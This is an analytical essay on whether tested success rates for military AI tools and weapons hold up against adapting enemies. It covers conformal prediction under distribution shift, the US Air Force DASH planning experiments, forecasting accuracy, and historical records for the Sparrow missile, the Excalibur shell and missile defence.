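Mobility Engineering's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* shows why an army would object to trusting the number only under tested conditions. The US Army researchers it covers want neural networks to detect when their outputs are reliable. But they also expect enemies to destroy platforms, cut communications and feed false data to sensors. The Army relies on the AI to keep working under those conditions, when a cautious system would abstain most.

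Whether abstaining helps depends on how the decision is then made. Suppose that in the hard cases the system would be right 60% of the time and a hurried operator 55%. Passing a hundred such cases to the operator would add five errors. If the operator could check a second sensor and be right 75% of the time, passing them on would prevent fifteen. People who favour acting on the number can fairly say that a weak prediction may still be better than the operator's judgment, but nobody can tell whether it is outside the tested range, because the system's accuracy there is unknown.

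### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets such thresholds so that errors stay below a chosen rate. It returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set omits the truth no more often than that. It works with any model because it relies on the model's results on cases with known answers and doesn't require its confidence scores to be true probabilities. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), which uses the method to decide when to raise an alert about an aircraft's safety, gives the formula used here.

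Suppose a model labels vehicles as launchers, fuel trucks or buses. Its developers collect 19 calibration cases, which are vehicles whose identity they know and which the model did not train on. For each one they compute an error score, which is 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave a real launcher 0.87 for "launcher", the error score is 0.13.

The developers sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest and choose a miss rate, here 10%. The cut-off is the score in position k, where

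k = (number of calibration cases + 1) × (1 − miss rate), rounded up

This gives 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the five largest scores are 0.41, 0.48, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.82, the 18th smallest is 0.64. For each new vehicle, the system lists every label with an error score of at most 0.64, which means a confidence of at least 0.36.

| New vehicle | Launcher | Fuel truck | Bus | Labels in the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
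| A | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Launcher |
| B | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 | Launcher, fuel truck |
| C | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | None |

If the new vehicle comes from the same source as the other 19, the error score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct label whenever that score lands in the first 18 places, which happens at least 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) points out that this method combines naturally with abstaining. The system can answer when the set contains exactly one label, as for vehicle A, and decline for vehicles B and C.

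But the 90%, like the 95% in Roth's talk, is an average over all cases, and may not hold for the vehicles that get a single label. Suppose that out of 100 vehicles, 60 get one label and 40 get two, and that all 40 pairs include the correct label. If 50 of the 60 single labels are correct, the system reaches 90% overall, but an operator who fires only when there is a single label would be wrong about 17% of the time. Better mathematics can't fully solve this problem. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that no method can guarantee an exact rate for every kind of case without making assumptions about the data.

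The number of calibration cases also limits the guarantee. A 1% miss rate requires the 20th score, but there are only 19, so the system could guarantee that rate only by listing every label every time. A useful 99% guarantee requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999. An army may have that many pictures of trucks, but not of a missile that the enemy has fired six times.

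### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

The guarantee assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. An enemy who adapts will break this assumption. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a limit on how much damage this can do:

coverage ≥ 1 − δ − d − 1/(n + 1)

Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the truth. The distance d is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If 30% of attacks now use a new decoy and the rest are unchanged, d is 0.3. With a chosen miss rate of 10% and 999 calibration cases, coverage is then at least about 60%. If the sets were wrong for every attack that used the decoy and right for 90% of the others, coverage would be 63% (0.7 × 0.9), so a good decoy could bring coverage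 close to the bound.

The paper also tested a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88%. Coverage stayed well above the bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. This is limited reassurance, because coverage can exceed a low bound and still be far short of 88%. Also, nobody wrote those questions after studying this model's mistakes, and a commander can't calculate d before the enemy acts.

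Large shifts also happen without an enemy. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined models exposed to data shifts from the COVID-19 pandemic. On the tasks where coverage failed catastrophically, the distributions of old and new scores differed by 0.68 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) surveys many of the corrections researchers have for this, including methods that give some calibration cases more weight than others. If night images made up 20% of the calibration cases and make up 60% of the new ones, each night case counts three times and each day case counts half. This works if the mix of images has changed but their meaning has not. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* describes an attack that exploits models' tendency to conform and leaves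 the input unchanged. Every case then keeps a weight of 1, so reweighting does nothing, and it would fail in the same way for the pickup trucks.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses unlabelled images from the new conditions, which a unit in the field could collect easily. The model labels them provisionally, with some randomness where it is unsure, and these labels help set a new cut-off. On three standard image collections, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger sets, so an operator would see answers such as "launcher or fuel truck" more often. If the model confidently labels decoys as launchers, the provisional labels will repeat the mistake.

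*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that some variants of conformal prediction are meant to keep their guarantees when someone deliberately alters the input. Such guarantees usually require a limit on how much the input can change. Engineers can set that limit for noise added to an image, but it is hard to set one for a decoy such as an inflatable launcher.

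Online methods need no such limit, because they adjust after every outcome. Suppose the target miss rate is 10%. After each miss, the system lowers its working miss rate by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the sets larger, and after each correct set it raises the rate by half a point. One miss balances nine correct sets, so the long-run miss rate stays near 10% whatever the enemy does. But if a new enemy decoy causes three misses in a row, the working rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, then 1%, then below zero, at which point the system lists every label and gives the operator no advice. The method also needs the correct answer after each case, which is often unavailable in combat.

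These repairs mostly make the system report uncertainty where it would otherwise have given a wrong answer. That helps a commander who can postpone a strike, but it is of little use to a crew facing a missile thirty seconds away.

### What official guidance requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) comes close to Oktenli's position. It requires testing to establish that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures. A conformal guarantee can't meet that standard, because it assumes an enemy who doesn't adapt. The directive also requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its operational limits to end it or seek further input from the operator.

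The directive governs weapons, but much of the software that ranks targets or compares plans is not part of a weapon. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that such software has escaped close policy scrutiny because of a flawed presumption that it preserves human judgement.

The directive is also due for revision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. The deadline fell in early September. The 2023 text is the latest version listed in the 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

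The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, gives more detailed procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, military users try a system under realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing, during development.

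Other American policies encourage speed. Kane and Chaudhry report that a Pentagon board may waive testing rules that are not set by statute, and that the department wants to adopt new AI models within 30 days. A record of tested conditions applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Engineers could run a new version on stored cases and recalculate its conformal cut-off within a day, but new field trials against jamming and decoys could easily take longer than a month.

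British and NATO documents state the same principle more generally. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and for testing within them throughout a system's life. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for regular checks that systems still perform acceptably, particularly when forces deploy them in new contexts. Neither set of principles specifies how many trials are enough, or what an operator should see when a case falls outside the tested range.

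## The case that a plan's chance of success cannot be verified

Testers can measure a classifier's accuracy by showing it a thousand photographs of trucks and counting the correct labels, but they can't measure a plan's success rate this way because no army can fight the same battle a thousand times. Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, bases his case on this difference. He accepts validation and calibration as reasons to trust software that recognises enemy vehicles. Even if an operator doubts a label at the time, somebody can check it later, and engineers can retrain a model that keeps making mistakes. Software that proposes plans or predicts an enemy's intentions is harder to check because its answers "may remain contestable even after the fact".

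The result also does not show whether to trust the next recommendation, because the best available plan can fail and a poor one can succeed by luck. For example, an armoured column might reach a bridge only because of fog that was not in the software's data.

Pfaff borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from *Radical Uncertainty*, a book by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. More data or computing power can bring people closer to the right answer to a puzzle, but a mystery has no objectively correct solution, however much data they collect. The location of an enemy's artillery is a puzzle, while the terms an enemy government would accept after losing a province are closer to a mystery, since its leaders may not have decided.

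For mysteries, Pfaff would judge how well the whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings, rather than whether the model is accurate. Commanders would check whether the team notices what matters, whether its explanations are plausible, and whether it changes its mind when events go against it. They would repeat these checks in every decision cycle and watch for drift. Suppose a team expects the enemy to defend a ridge and finds it empty. If the team adapts well, it asks whether the enemy ever wanted the ridge instead of applying the same plan to the next one. Pfaff points out that predators don't need to catch everything they chase, only enough to survive. Pfaff's monograph *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues for judging the team as a whole because AI systems redistribute thinking between people and machines, rather than just speeding up what staffs already do.

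### What a single outcome can settle

Pfaff's examples conflate two claims. "This plan has an 80% chance of taking the bridge by dawn" is about an event that will either have happened by dawn or not. "This is the best plan" can't be checked, because nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out. The best plan that fails and the bad plan that gets lucky are both problems for this second claim, which is not part of a predicted success rate.

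Even one outcome gives some evidence about whether a system's predictions are accurate. Suppose a commander wonders whether plans that the system rates at 95% really succeed that often, or only 60% of the time. A failure is eight times as likely if the true rate is 60% as it is if the rate is 95% (0.40/0.05). If the commander started at nine to one in the system's favour, the odds should be close to even after one failure, and about seven to one against the system after a second, independent failure. A success changes the odds much less, by a factor of about 1.6 (0.95/0.60).

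Pfaff's own standard also depends on comparing predictions with results, since that is the only way a staff can notice that its understanding has drifted. Written probabilities would make the comparison easier. Without them, a team could describe every setback as adaptation. A team can also adapt quickly and still lose. The objection applies equally to a colonel who gives a plan a four-in-five chance, so it is no reason to prefer human estimates to machine ones.

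In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay instead separate prediction from judgement. They argue that AI makes predictions easier to produce, which makes good data and human judgement about goals more valuable. Automation suits tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, and decisions about war often have neither. In the threshold rule for when to act, p is the prediction, while B (the gain from success) and C (the harm from failure) are matters of judgement.

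A plan's probability of success, p, also depends on judgement, because someone has to define success. The same plan might have an 80% chance of taking a bridge by dawn and a 45% chance of doing so with fewer than fifty casualties.

### Combat models

Software can estimate a plan's chance of success with a combat model, a set of equations or rules for working out each side's losses. One of the simplest dates from the First World War, when the engineer Frederick Lanchester assumed that each side loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. If A and B are the sizes of the two forces, and a and b are the rates at which one soldier on each side disables opponents, then

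dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

and side A wins a fight to the finish if aA² is greater than bB². With 1,000 soldiers against 800 who are equally effective, side A wins and has 600 left.

An analyst who isn't sure how effective the enemy is can run the model many times with different values of b/a. Side A loses only when the ratio is above 1.56 (1,000²/800²), so if the values range from 0.8 to 1.2, it wins every run and the software reports a 100% chance of success. But if the enemy has dug in and is really 1.6 times as effective as side A, side A loses. The software counted the runs correctly, but they covered only the uncertainty that the analyst thought to include.

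Comparing such a model with a past battle is a weak test, because an analyst can choose values of a and b afterward that reproduce the battle's losses. A match then shows only that the equations are flexible. To test the model properly, the analyst would have to fix both values before the fighting starts. Minguela-Castro and colleagues found in a review that few combat models have been validated.

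Newer software has the same gap. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a program that generates plans during a ground battle and compares them by simulation. The paper concludes that such a program can finish a full analysis quickly enough to help in some situations, but does not establish whether an offline study could evaluate the simulated results.

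A related problem is the fog of war. In November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, the US Air Force's head of studies and analysis, conceded that it is "not something we really know how to incorporate", even for American forces (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He hopes that AI personas of commanders and operators will help, and plans to use the same tools to play the enemy.

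At the same event, retired general David Deptula noted that China hasn't recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe. Anyone designing a persona of a Chinese commander would therefore have little recent combat to compare it with. If a plan beats the persona in 80% of games, that figure measures how well the plan does against the designers' idea of an enemy.

Searching through more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose that every available plan has a true success rate of 50%, and that the simulation's estimate for each plan is off by a random amount, typically about ten percentage points. If a staff simulates three plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 58% on average. If software does the same with 300 plans, the highest estimate will be about 79% on average, though the chosen plan still has a 50% chance of success. Decision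 analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gives a commander reason to discount the top figure on a long list.

### DASH-2: faster plans, subtle errors

The best-known comparison of human and machine plans comes from the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each experiment brought together software developers and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, for about two weeks. After the first experiment, in 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

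In DASH-2, held that July, six companies and an Air Force team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes how they tested it in 45-minute simulations. Developers often sat next to the battle managers and used their feedback to improve the software. Some developers also ran through the simulation while airmen instructed them. The battle managers had therefore helped shape the software for this exercise, and its results might be worse with another crew and a different scenario.

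The software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while human staff took about sixteen minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense calculated that the software produced 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. Pfaff calls speed easy to measure, but the reported speed advantage still depended on who calculated it.

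In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same team, gave an example of the errors that made some of the plans unworkable. One plan chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A battle manager would need to know how the weapon finds its target to catch that mistake. Claude blamed the two-week schedule for such errors, because it left no time to build in checks.

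The U.S. Air Force said the software was about as accurate as people. That is compatible with what Claude said, since people make mistakes too, but at the same error rate, a tool that produces more solutions leaves more to check. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, the rate for one company's tool, a crew would receive about ninety bad solutions per problem, compared with about one if it received only three solutions.

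Checking all 300 plans at a minute each would take five hours. The software ranked its options, so a crew could check only the top few. The crew would then need to know how often the top-ranked option was sound, which an overall validity rate doesn't measure.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In DASH-3, two months later, seven teams' tools and military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up plans for broader problems. Some were routine, such as rerouting aircraft after an attack on their home base. Others were less familiar, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and the software took less than a minute. The pass rates of 97% for the best tool and 48% for people come from these plans.

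Breaking Defense names the evaluator only as the Air Force, so the organisation that ran the programme also graded it. Neither the Breaking Defense report nor Henley's official account identifies the people who rated the plans, or gives the number of plans or raters. Neither mentions any attempt to hide from the raters which plans came from software, so an outsider can't rule out that they recognised those plans and judged them more kindly or more harshly.

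The Air Force could have used a stricter design, such as blind grading. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes CADET, a tool that expands a commander's rough idea into hundreds of detailed tasks and tests the resulting plan against likely enemy actions. Its developers evaluated it in what they called a Turing-test-like experiment, in which judges didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced each plan. Blind grading removes one source of bias, but the judges are still rating plans on paper.

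A small number of plans would not by itself explain the gap. If people had produced only 25 plans and 12 had passed, their true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 67%, still far below 97%. A bigger worry is that the plans may repeat each other. If a tool writes 300 plans for one problem and they all rely on the same tanker aircraft, they will pass or fail together, so twenty problems with 300 plans each could provide little more evidence than twenty independent tests.

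The comparison was also between the best of several tools and the overall human result. Suppose that all seven tools had a true pass rate of 80%, and that raters graded twenty plans from each. The top scorer would get about 91% on average, by luck. Such luck can't explain a gap as wide as 97% against 48%, because if all seven tools were no better than people, the top scorer would average only about 63%. But an air force that bought one of the other six tools shouldn't expect 97%.

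The winning company also prepared more thoroughly. Both sides received about twenty pages of documents, but Ohlund told Breaking Defense that this company had converted all the data and narrative text into a form its algorithm could use. Many of the people were working outside their training, including a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put everyone under time pressure, and people forgot or misremembered details that the best software retained.

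SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* adds that the operators ranged from junior to senior, and that the Air Force had picked the companies whose proposals showed the best understanding of the problem. The 48% is therefore a fair measure of how well a crew of mixed experience handles an unfamiliar problem in a hurry, which happens in war, but a poor estimate of how well experts plan the missions they train for.

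Weather had caused the error that Claude described after DASH-2, but DASH-3 tested weather only lightly. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The lieutenant colonel whose squadron hosted the experiment told SIGNAL Media that weather was an important part of it, but according to Henley, Ohlund said weather wasn't a primary focus.

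A plan that passes as viable can still fail against an enemy who guesses the route. If plans that aren't viable always fail, the overall success rate is the share of plans that are viable multiplied by the share of viable plans that succeed. If 40% of the machine's viable plans succeeded, its overall rate would be 39% (0.97 × 0.40). To match that, people would need 81% of their viable plans to succeed (0.48 × 0.81), about twice the machine's 40%. That seems unlikely, but the experiment couldn't measure how often viable plans succeed.

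The experiment shows that well-prepared software can turn an unfamiliar briefing into workable drafts far more reliably than a rushed crew can. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of thirteen steps towards an executable plan.

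Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News that people and machines together would outperform either alone (*Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*). Pfaff would most want to see that comparison, but the 97% and 48% figures don't provide it, because neither measures how well a crew did when it used the software and corrected its mistakes.

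Later results have mostly concerned speed. In July 2026, DefenseScoop reported on a follow-up experiment held that May. Ohlund said the analysis was still going on and early trends showed much faster decisions. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no viability rate, though it describes software that measured each trial of a 2026 sprint as it ran. It quotes Ohlund as saying the experiments now present problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems make the experiments more like war, but also make the plans harder to grade as valid or invalid.

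### Scoring many plans together

A forecaster can collect every day that had an 80% chance of rain and count the wet ones, even though no two days have the same weather. An army could do the same with plans. Before each operation, staff would record the predicted success rate, what counts as success and the deadline. Of fifty plans given an 80% chance and carried out over a year, about forty should succeed. The plans can differ because the count tests whoever makes the predictions, not any single plan.

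This answers Pfaff well as far as success rates are concerned. It would even reveal the optimizer's curse. Although no single failure could show the overestimate, the record would show it if a system kept choosing plans it rated 79% likely to succeed and half of them failed.

A record of predictions and outcomes would still have gaps. Commanders carry out only the plans they choose, so nobody learns whether the rejected plans would have succeeded as often as predicted. Plans in the same campaign can also fail for the same reason. If fifty plans all assume that the enemy's radar can't detect low-flying aircraft, and it can, the fifty failures amount to roughly one test of that assumption. A commander who sees a 30% chance of success may also add a second battalion, and the result is then for a different plan from the one the system assessed.

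People with access to secret forecasts can still check them against what happened. David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this for 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). The forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. When the analysts erred, they were mostly less confident than their record justified. So experts can attach meaningful probabilities to one-off political and military events, including some that Pfaff might call mysteries. But forecasting events abroad is a different task from predicting whether one's own plan will work.

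AI systems have begun to show some of the same ability. In ForecastBench, a running contest from the Forecasting Research Institute, language models and people predict events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have read the answers. The main measure is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, on which lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests, and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. From the trend, it projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

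These results are evidence against the idea that a machine's probability for a one-off event must be meaningless, but they are less informative about military plans. Some of the contest's questions do concern war, such as whether a country will see more battles in the coming month than its recent average. The recent past is a strong guide to a question like that, and models may also be able to use news reports and prediction market prices. A secret raid has no news coverage or prediction market, so a good score on public questions doesn't show that a language model's odds for a plan are reliable.

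Average scores are also a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts rare events. If something happens in 2% of cases, a forecaster who always answers 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0196. One who always answers 0% gets 0.0200, which is almost as good, despite missing the event every time it happens. A contest made up mostly of ordinary questions could therefore rank a model highly even if it never predicted a surprise attack.

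Contests also depend on questions that a published statistic or a reliable news report can settle. After a strike, however, the two sides may disagree for years about what it destroyed. The enemy also wants the plan to fail and will change its behaviour if it guesses what is coming, whereas a contestant's forecast doesn't affect the unemployment rate.

The Air Force could test for some of this without a war. In a future sprint, each plan could include a predicted success rate. Human officers playing the enemy could try to defeat the plan without knowing whether a person or a machine had written it, and referees would record whether it achieved its stated result. A combat model would still calculate the losses.

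## Do tested success rates hold when the enemy responds?

Success rates are easier to check for weapons than for plans. Armed forces fire the same type of missile many times, first on a test range and later at an enemy, so analysts can compare the two rates. One of the fullest records is for the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that American fighters carried in Vietnam.

*Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a 2015 study from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, gives the usual figures for the Sparrow missile. American crews fired 340 Sparrows between 1965 and 1968 and scored 27 hits, or 8%. In 1972 and 1973 they fired 272 and scored 29 hits, or 11%. In the 1991 Gulf War, US Air Force crews fired 67 of an improved version and scored 34 hits, or 51%.

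That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because it seems to use kills for Vietnam but hits for Iraq. In an earlier history of guided weapons for CSBA, Barry Watts (2007) counted 97 hits and 56 kills in Vietnam, and 56 is also the sum of the 27 and 29 "hits". For the 67 launches in 1991, he counted 30 hits and 24 kills. By his count, the hit rate rose from 16% in Vietnam to 45% in Iraq, and the kill rate rose from 9% to 36%.

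Even the number of launches in 1991 is uncertain. The figure of 67 comes from logistics records, which may include missiles ruined by sand or rough handling rather than fired. When Watts counted only the engagements in which an Iraqi aircraft went down, the same F-15 fighters had fired 40 Sparrows for 24 kills, or 60%. He thinks this is the better guide, and the air command's daily reports, which list only 43 Sparrows fired on combat sorties, support his view. But his count leaves out any engagement in which every missile missed, and he mentions a pilot who saw two F-15s fire without scoring a kill. The true kill rate was probably between 36% and 60%.

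### Why the Sparrow missed

In 1968 the US Navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out why so few of the missiles its fighters fired scored kills. His five teams followed the missiles from the factory to the cockpit. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) breaks a Sparrow missile firing into steps and gives the share of firings that got through each one.

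| Step | New missiles in monitoring tests | Fleet firings in the United States | Combat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter's radar and missile control system works | 87% | 57% | Not known separately |
| Missile works | 82% | 65% | Not known separately |
| Both of these work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Missile does not misfire | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew fires it correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
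| All steps succeed | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The 57% is the closest figure here to a tested success rate, although it comes from checks on newly built missiles rather than a prewar forecast. The 13% covers the steps up to the fuze and doesn't require the target to crash, which is probably why it is closer to Watts's hit rate for Vietnam than to his kill rate.

More than half of the decline happened before the missiles faced an enemy. Success fell by a factor of about 2.5 from the factory's missiles to the fleet's, then by a further factor of about 1.8 from fleet firings to combat.

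An F-4 fighter could carry four Sparrows. If each had a 57% chance of success, four independent shots would have a 97% chance of at least one success, as with the missile-defence interceptors. At 13% each, the chance would be 43%. Watts writes that once crews knew how unreliable the missile was, they became more inclined to fire salvos of two or even four at one enemy aircraft. Duddy (2025), in *Air-to-Air missile reliability problems during the air war over North Vietnam*, adds that downing an aircraft often took several shots from more than one fighter.

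**Maintenance** explains most of the first drop. The weakest part was the fighter's radar and control system, which worked in 87% of the monitoring tests but 57% of the fleet firings. On the Navy's newer F-4s, it ran for five to ten hours between failures, and its built-in test traced a fault to a replaceable part 18% of the time. A missile guidance unit sent back to the United States for repair was gone for about nine months. Carrier launches and landings also shook the missiles, whose electronics still used vacuum tubes.

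Missiles can also fail in combat for reasons unrelated to the enemy. Engineers had designed the Sparrow to leave the aircraft along a rail, then adapted it to a launcher that pushed it clear before the motor lit. The missile misfired in 25% of combat firings, and Ault's team blamed most of those misfires on the adaptation. A test on a rail would not have revealed the problem.

**Target type** mattered because the designers had expected the targets to be large bombers flying high and straight, but over Vietnam crews fired at small fighters flying low. After a crew committed to a shot, the radar and missile needed about 5.2 seconds before launch, in which time a fighter at 500 knots covers about 1.3 kilometres. A bomber on a steady course would still be where the computer predicted, but a turning fighter might not.

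Range was hard to judge in a turning fight. In a tight turn, the gap between the Sparrow missile's shortest and longest effective range could shrink to 500 feet. F-4 crews had to look down at cockpit instruments to check whether they were inside it, while watching an enemy who was trying to get behind them. According to Watts, more than a third of the Sparrow shots from 1965 to 1968 were outside the missile's limits. If none of those shots could have succeeded and crews had held them all back, the 26 kills he counts for those years would have taken about 220 missiles instead of 331. That would have raised the kill rate only from 8% to about 12%.

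Rules of engagement are a common excuse for the Sparrow missile's record. The Sparrow could hit a target too far away to see, but crews who fired at that range risked shooting down an American aircraft. Navy crews generally needed either an order from a control ship or two independent sources confirming that a distant target was hostile. Air Force rules were looser, but crews were still wary. In one incident, controllers declared a radar contact hostile, but the pilot insisted on looking first, and it turned out to be a flight of US Navy F-4s.

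The Sparrow rarely succeeded in Vietnam even when crews fired it at the range its designers intended. *Promise and Reality* (Higby, 2005), a paper written at the US Air War College, counts 61 shots from beyond visual range, of which two, or 3%, resulted in kills. There were too few shots to prove that distance made the missile less effective, but the results don't support the idea that it would have done well if the rules had allowed more long-range shots.

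**Enemy manoeuvre** affected several rows of the table at once. North Vietnamese pilots learned to fly very low, where echoes from the ground hid them from the F-4's radar. This required no new equipment and defeated the missile before launch. Hard turns narrowed the range of distances from which a shot could work, so a miss that the Navy recorded as a crew's mistake might have been caused as much by the enemy's turn. The success rate for the crew's step fell from 96% in fleet firings to 68% in combat, by far the largest drop of the four steps, and that drop can't be divided neatly between bad training and good opponents.

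The Navy's results in air combat improved even though the Sparrow remained unreliable. Between October 1967 and October 1968, its F-4 crews shot down three enemy fighters and lost six of their own. After Ault's review, the Navy set up the Topgun school, where crews practised against aircraft similar to the enemy's. From January 1972 to January 1973, its fighter squadrons shot down 24 aircraft and lost two. The Sidewinder, a simpler heat-seeking missile, accounted for 23 of those kills, and the Sparrow for one. A "dogfight" version of the Sparrow had arrived by then, but about two-thirds of the Sparrows that both services fired in 1971–73 malfunctioned.

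The missile needed new electronics. Higby credits Israeli crews with 12 kills from 23 radar-guided missiles over Lebanon in 1982. By 1991, American crews had a more reliable Sparrow, better radars and much more realistic training. They also had radar aircraft, which found and identified the enemy first in 27 of the 33 victories over aeroplanes that CSBA examined.

The opponent had also changed. Higby writes that Iraqi pilots in 1991 took no evasive action when a radar locked on to them, because either their warning equipment had failed or nobody had trained them to. In January 1999, American fighters fired three Sparrows and three newer radar-guided missiles at two Iraqi aircraft, and all six missed. Six shots in one encounter are too few to judge the missiles' success rate, but they are a reason not to assume the 1991 rate would hold against an enemy who turns away.

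### Jammed shells and altered missiles in Ukraine

The Sparrow's crews met many problems at once, but in Ukraine a single countermeasure was enough. Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers itself by GPS, had been working well there until jamming made it ineffective. Its receiver has to pick out faint signals from satellites, and a jammer on the ground can drown them in noise.

Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in written testimony in March 2024 that the Excalibur shell hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later. The Washington Post, which had seen confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that May that the rate had fallen below 10% over months, and that Ukraine had stopped using the shell in 2023. Both accounts say the rate fell below 10%, but they differ on how quickly.

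The success rate can collapse like this even when the shells still land fairly close to the target. In Washburn's formula for a weapon with a fixed lethal radius, a kill probability of 70% falls to 6% when the typical miss becomes 4.4 times as large. For example, this would happen if half the shells used to land within four metres of the target and half now land within about eighteen.

American guided bombs that also use GPS lost accuracy within weeks of reaching Ukraine in early 2023, according to the same Post report. The manufacturers modified them, and most were hitting their targets again later that year. Jamming disrupts a weapon's source of information but leaves its airframe and warhead intact, and engineers can sometimes restore the information with a better antenna or new software.

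Russia has also altered the missiles that Ukraine is trying to shoot down. A ballistic missile normally follows a predictable arc, so a Patriot battery can calculate where to send its interceptor. In an assessment that a Pentagon inspector general published in August 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russian missiles could now change course and that Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently against them. In October, the Financial Times reported that Ukraine had intercepted 37% of Russian ballistic missiles in August and 6% in September. It based the figures on Ukrainian air force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group in London.

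The fall from 37% to 6% in a month looks like Excalibur's, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. The rate covers ballistic missiles fired at any part of the country, including places that no Patriot battery protects, and it would also fall if crews ran short of interceptors. It also varies widely between attacks. According to the American assessment, Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June and shot down or suppressed seven of thirteen on 9 July. Those two attacks are too few to show that Patriot had improved. The figures are also the air force's own claims, and official claims for Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War are still disputed.

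The manoeuvring missiles probably lowered the interception rate, but we can't tell from the monthly figures by how much. Ukraine passes data from its engagements to the Pentagon and the manufacturers so that they can update Patriot's software. The Financial Times reported that the updates tend to lag behind Russia's changes. If Russia alters its missiles every month and engineers take two months to respond, each update will be for missiles that Russia has already altered again.

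### Missile defence: many claims, few tests

Some systems have no combat record that could be used to correct a tested success rate. The American defense system against long-range missiles, for example, has never faced a real attack. It is designed to destroy a warhead in space, midway through its flight, by ramming it with a small "kill vehicle" released from a rocket.

The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2019) reports 86 successes in 105 attempts since 2001, or 82%. That figure pools several systems. THAAD, which protects a region against shorter-range missiles, succeeded in all 15 attempts. The Navy's Aegis system succeeded in 40 of 49. The long-range system succeeded in 10 of 18, or 56%, counting from 1999. An American city attacked from another continent would rely mainly on the long-range system, so THAAD's perfect record would not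 apply.

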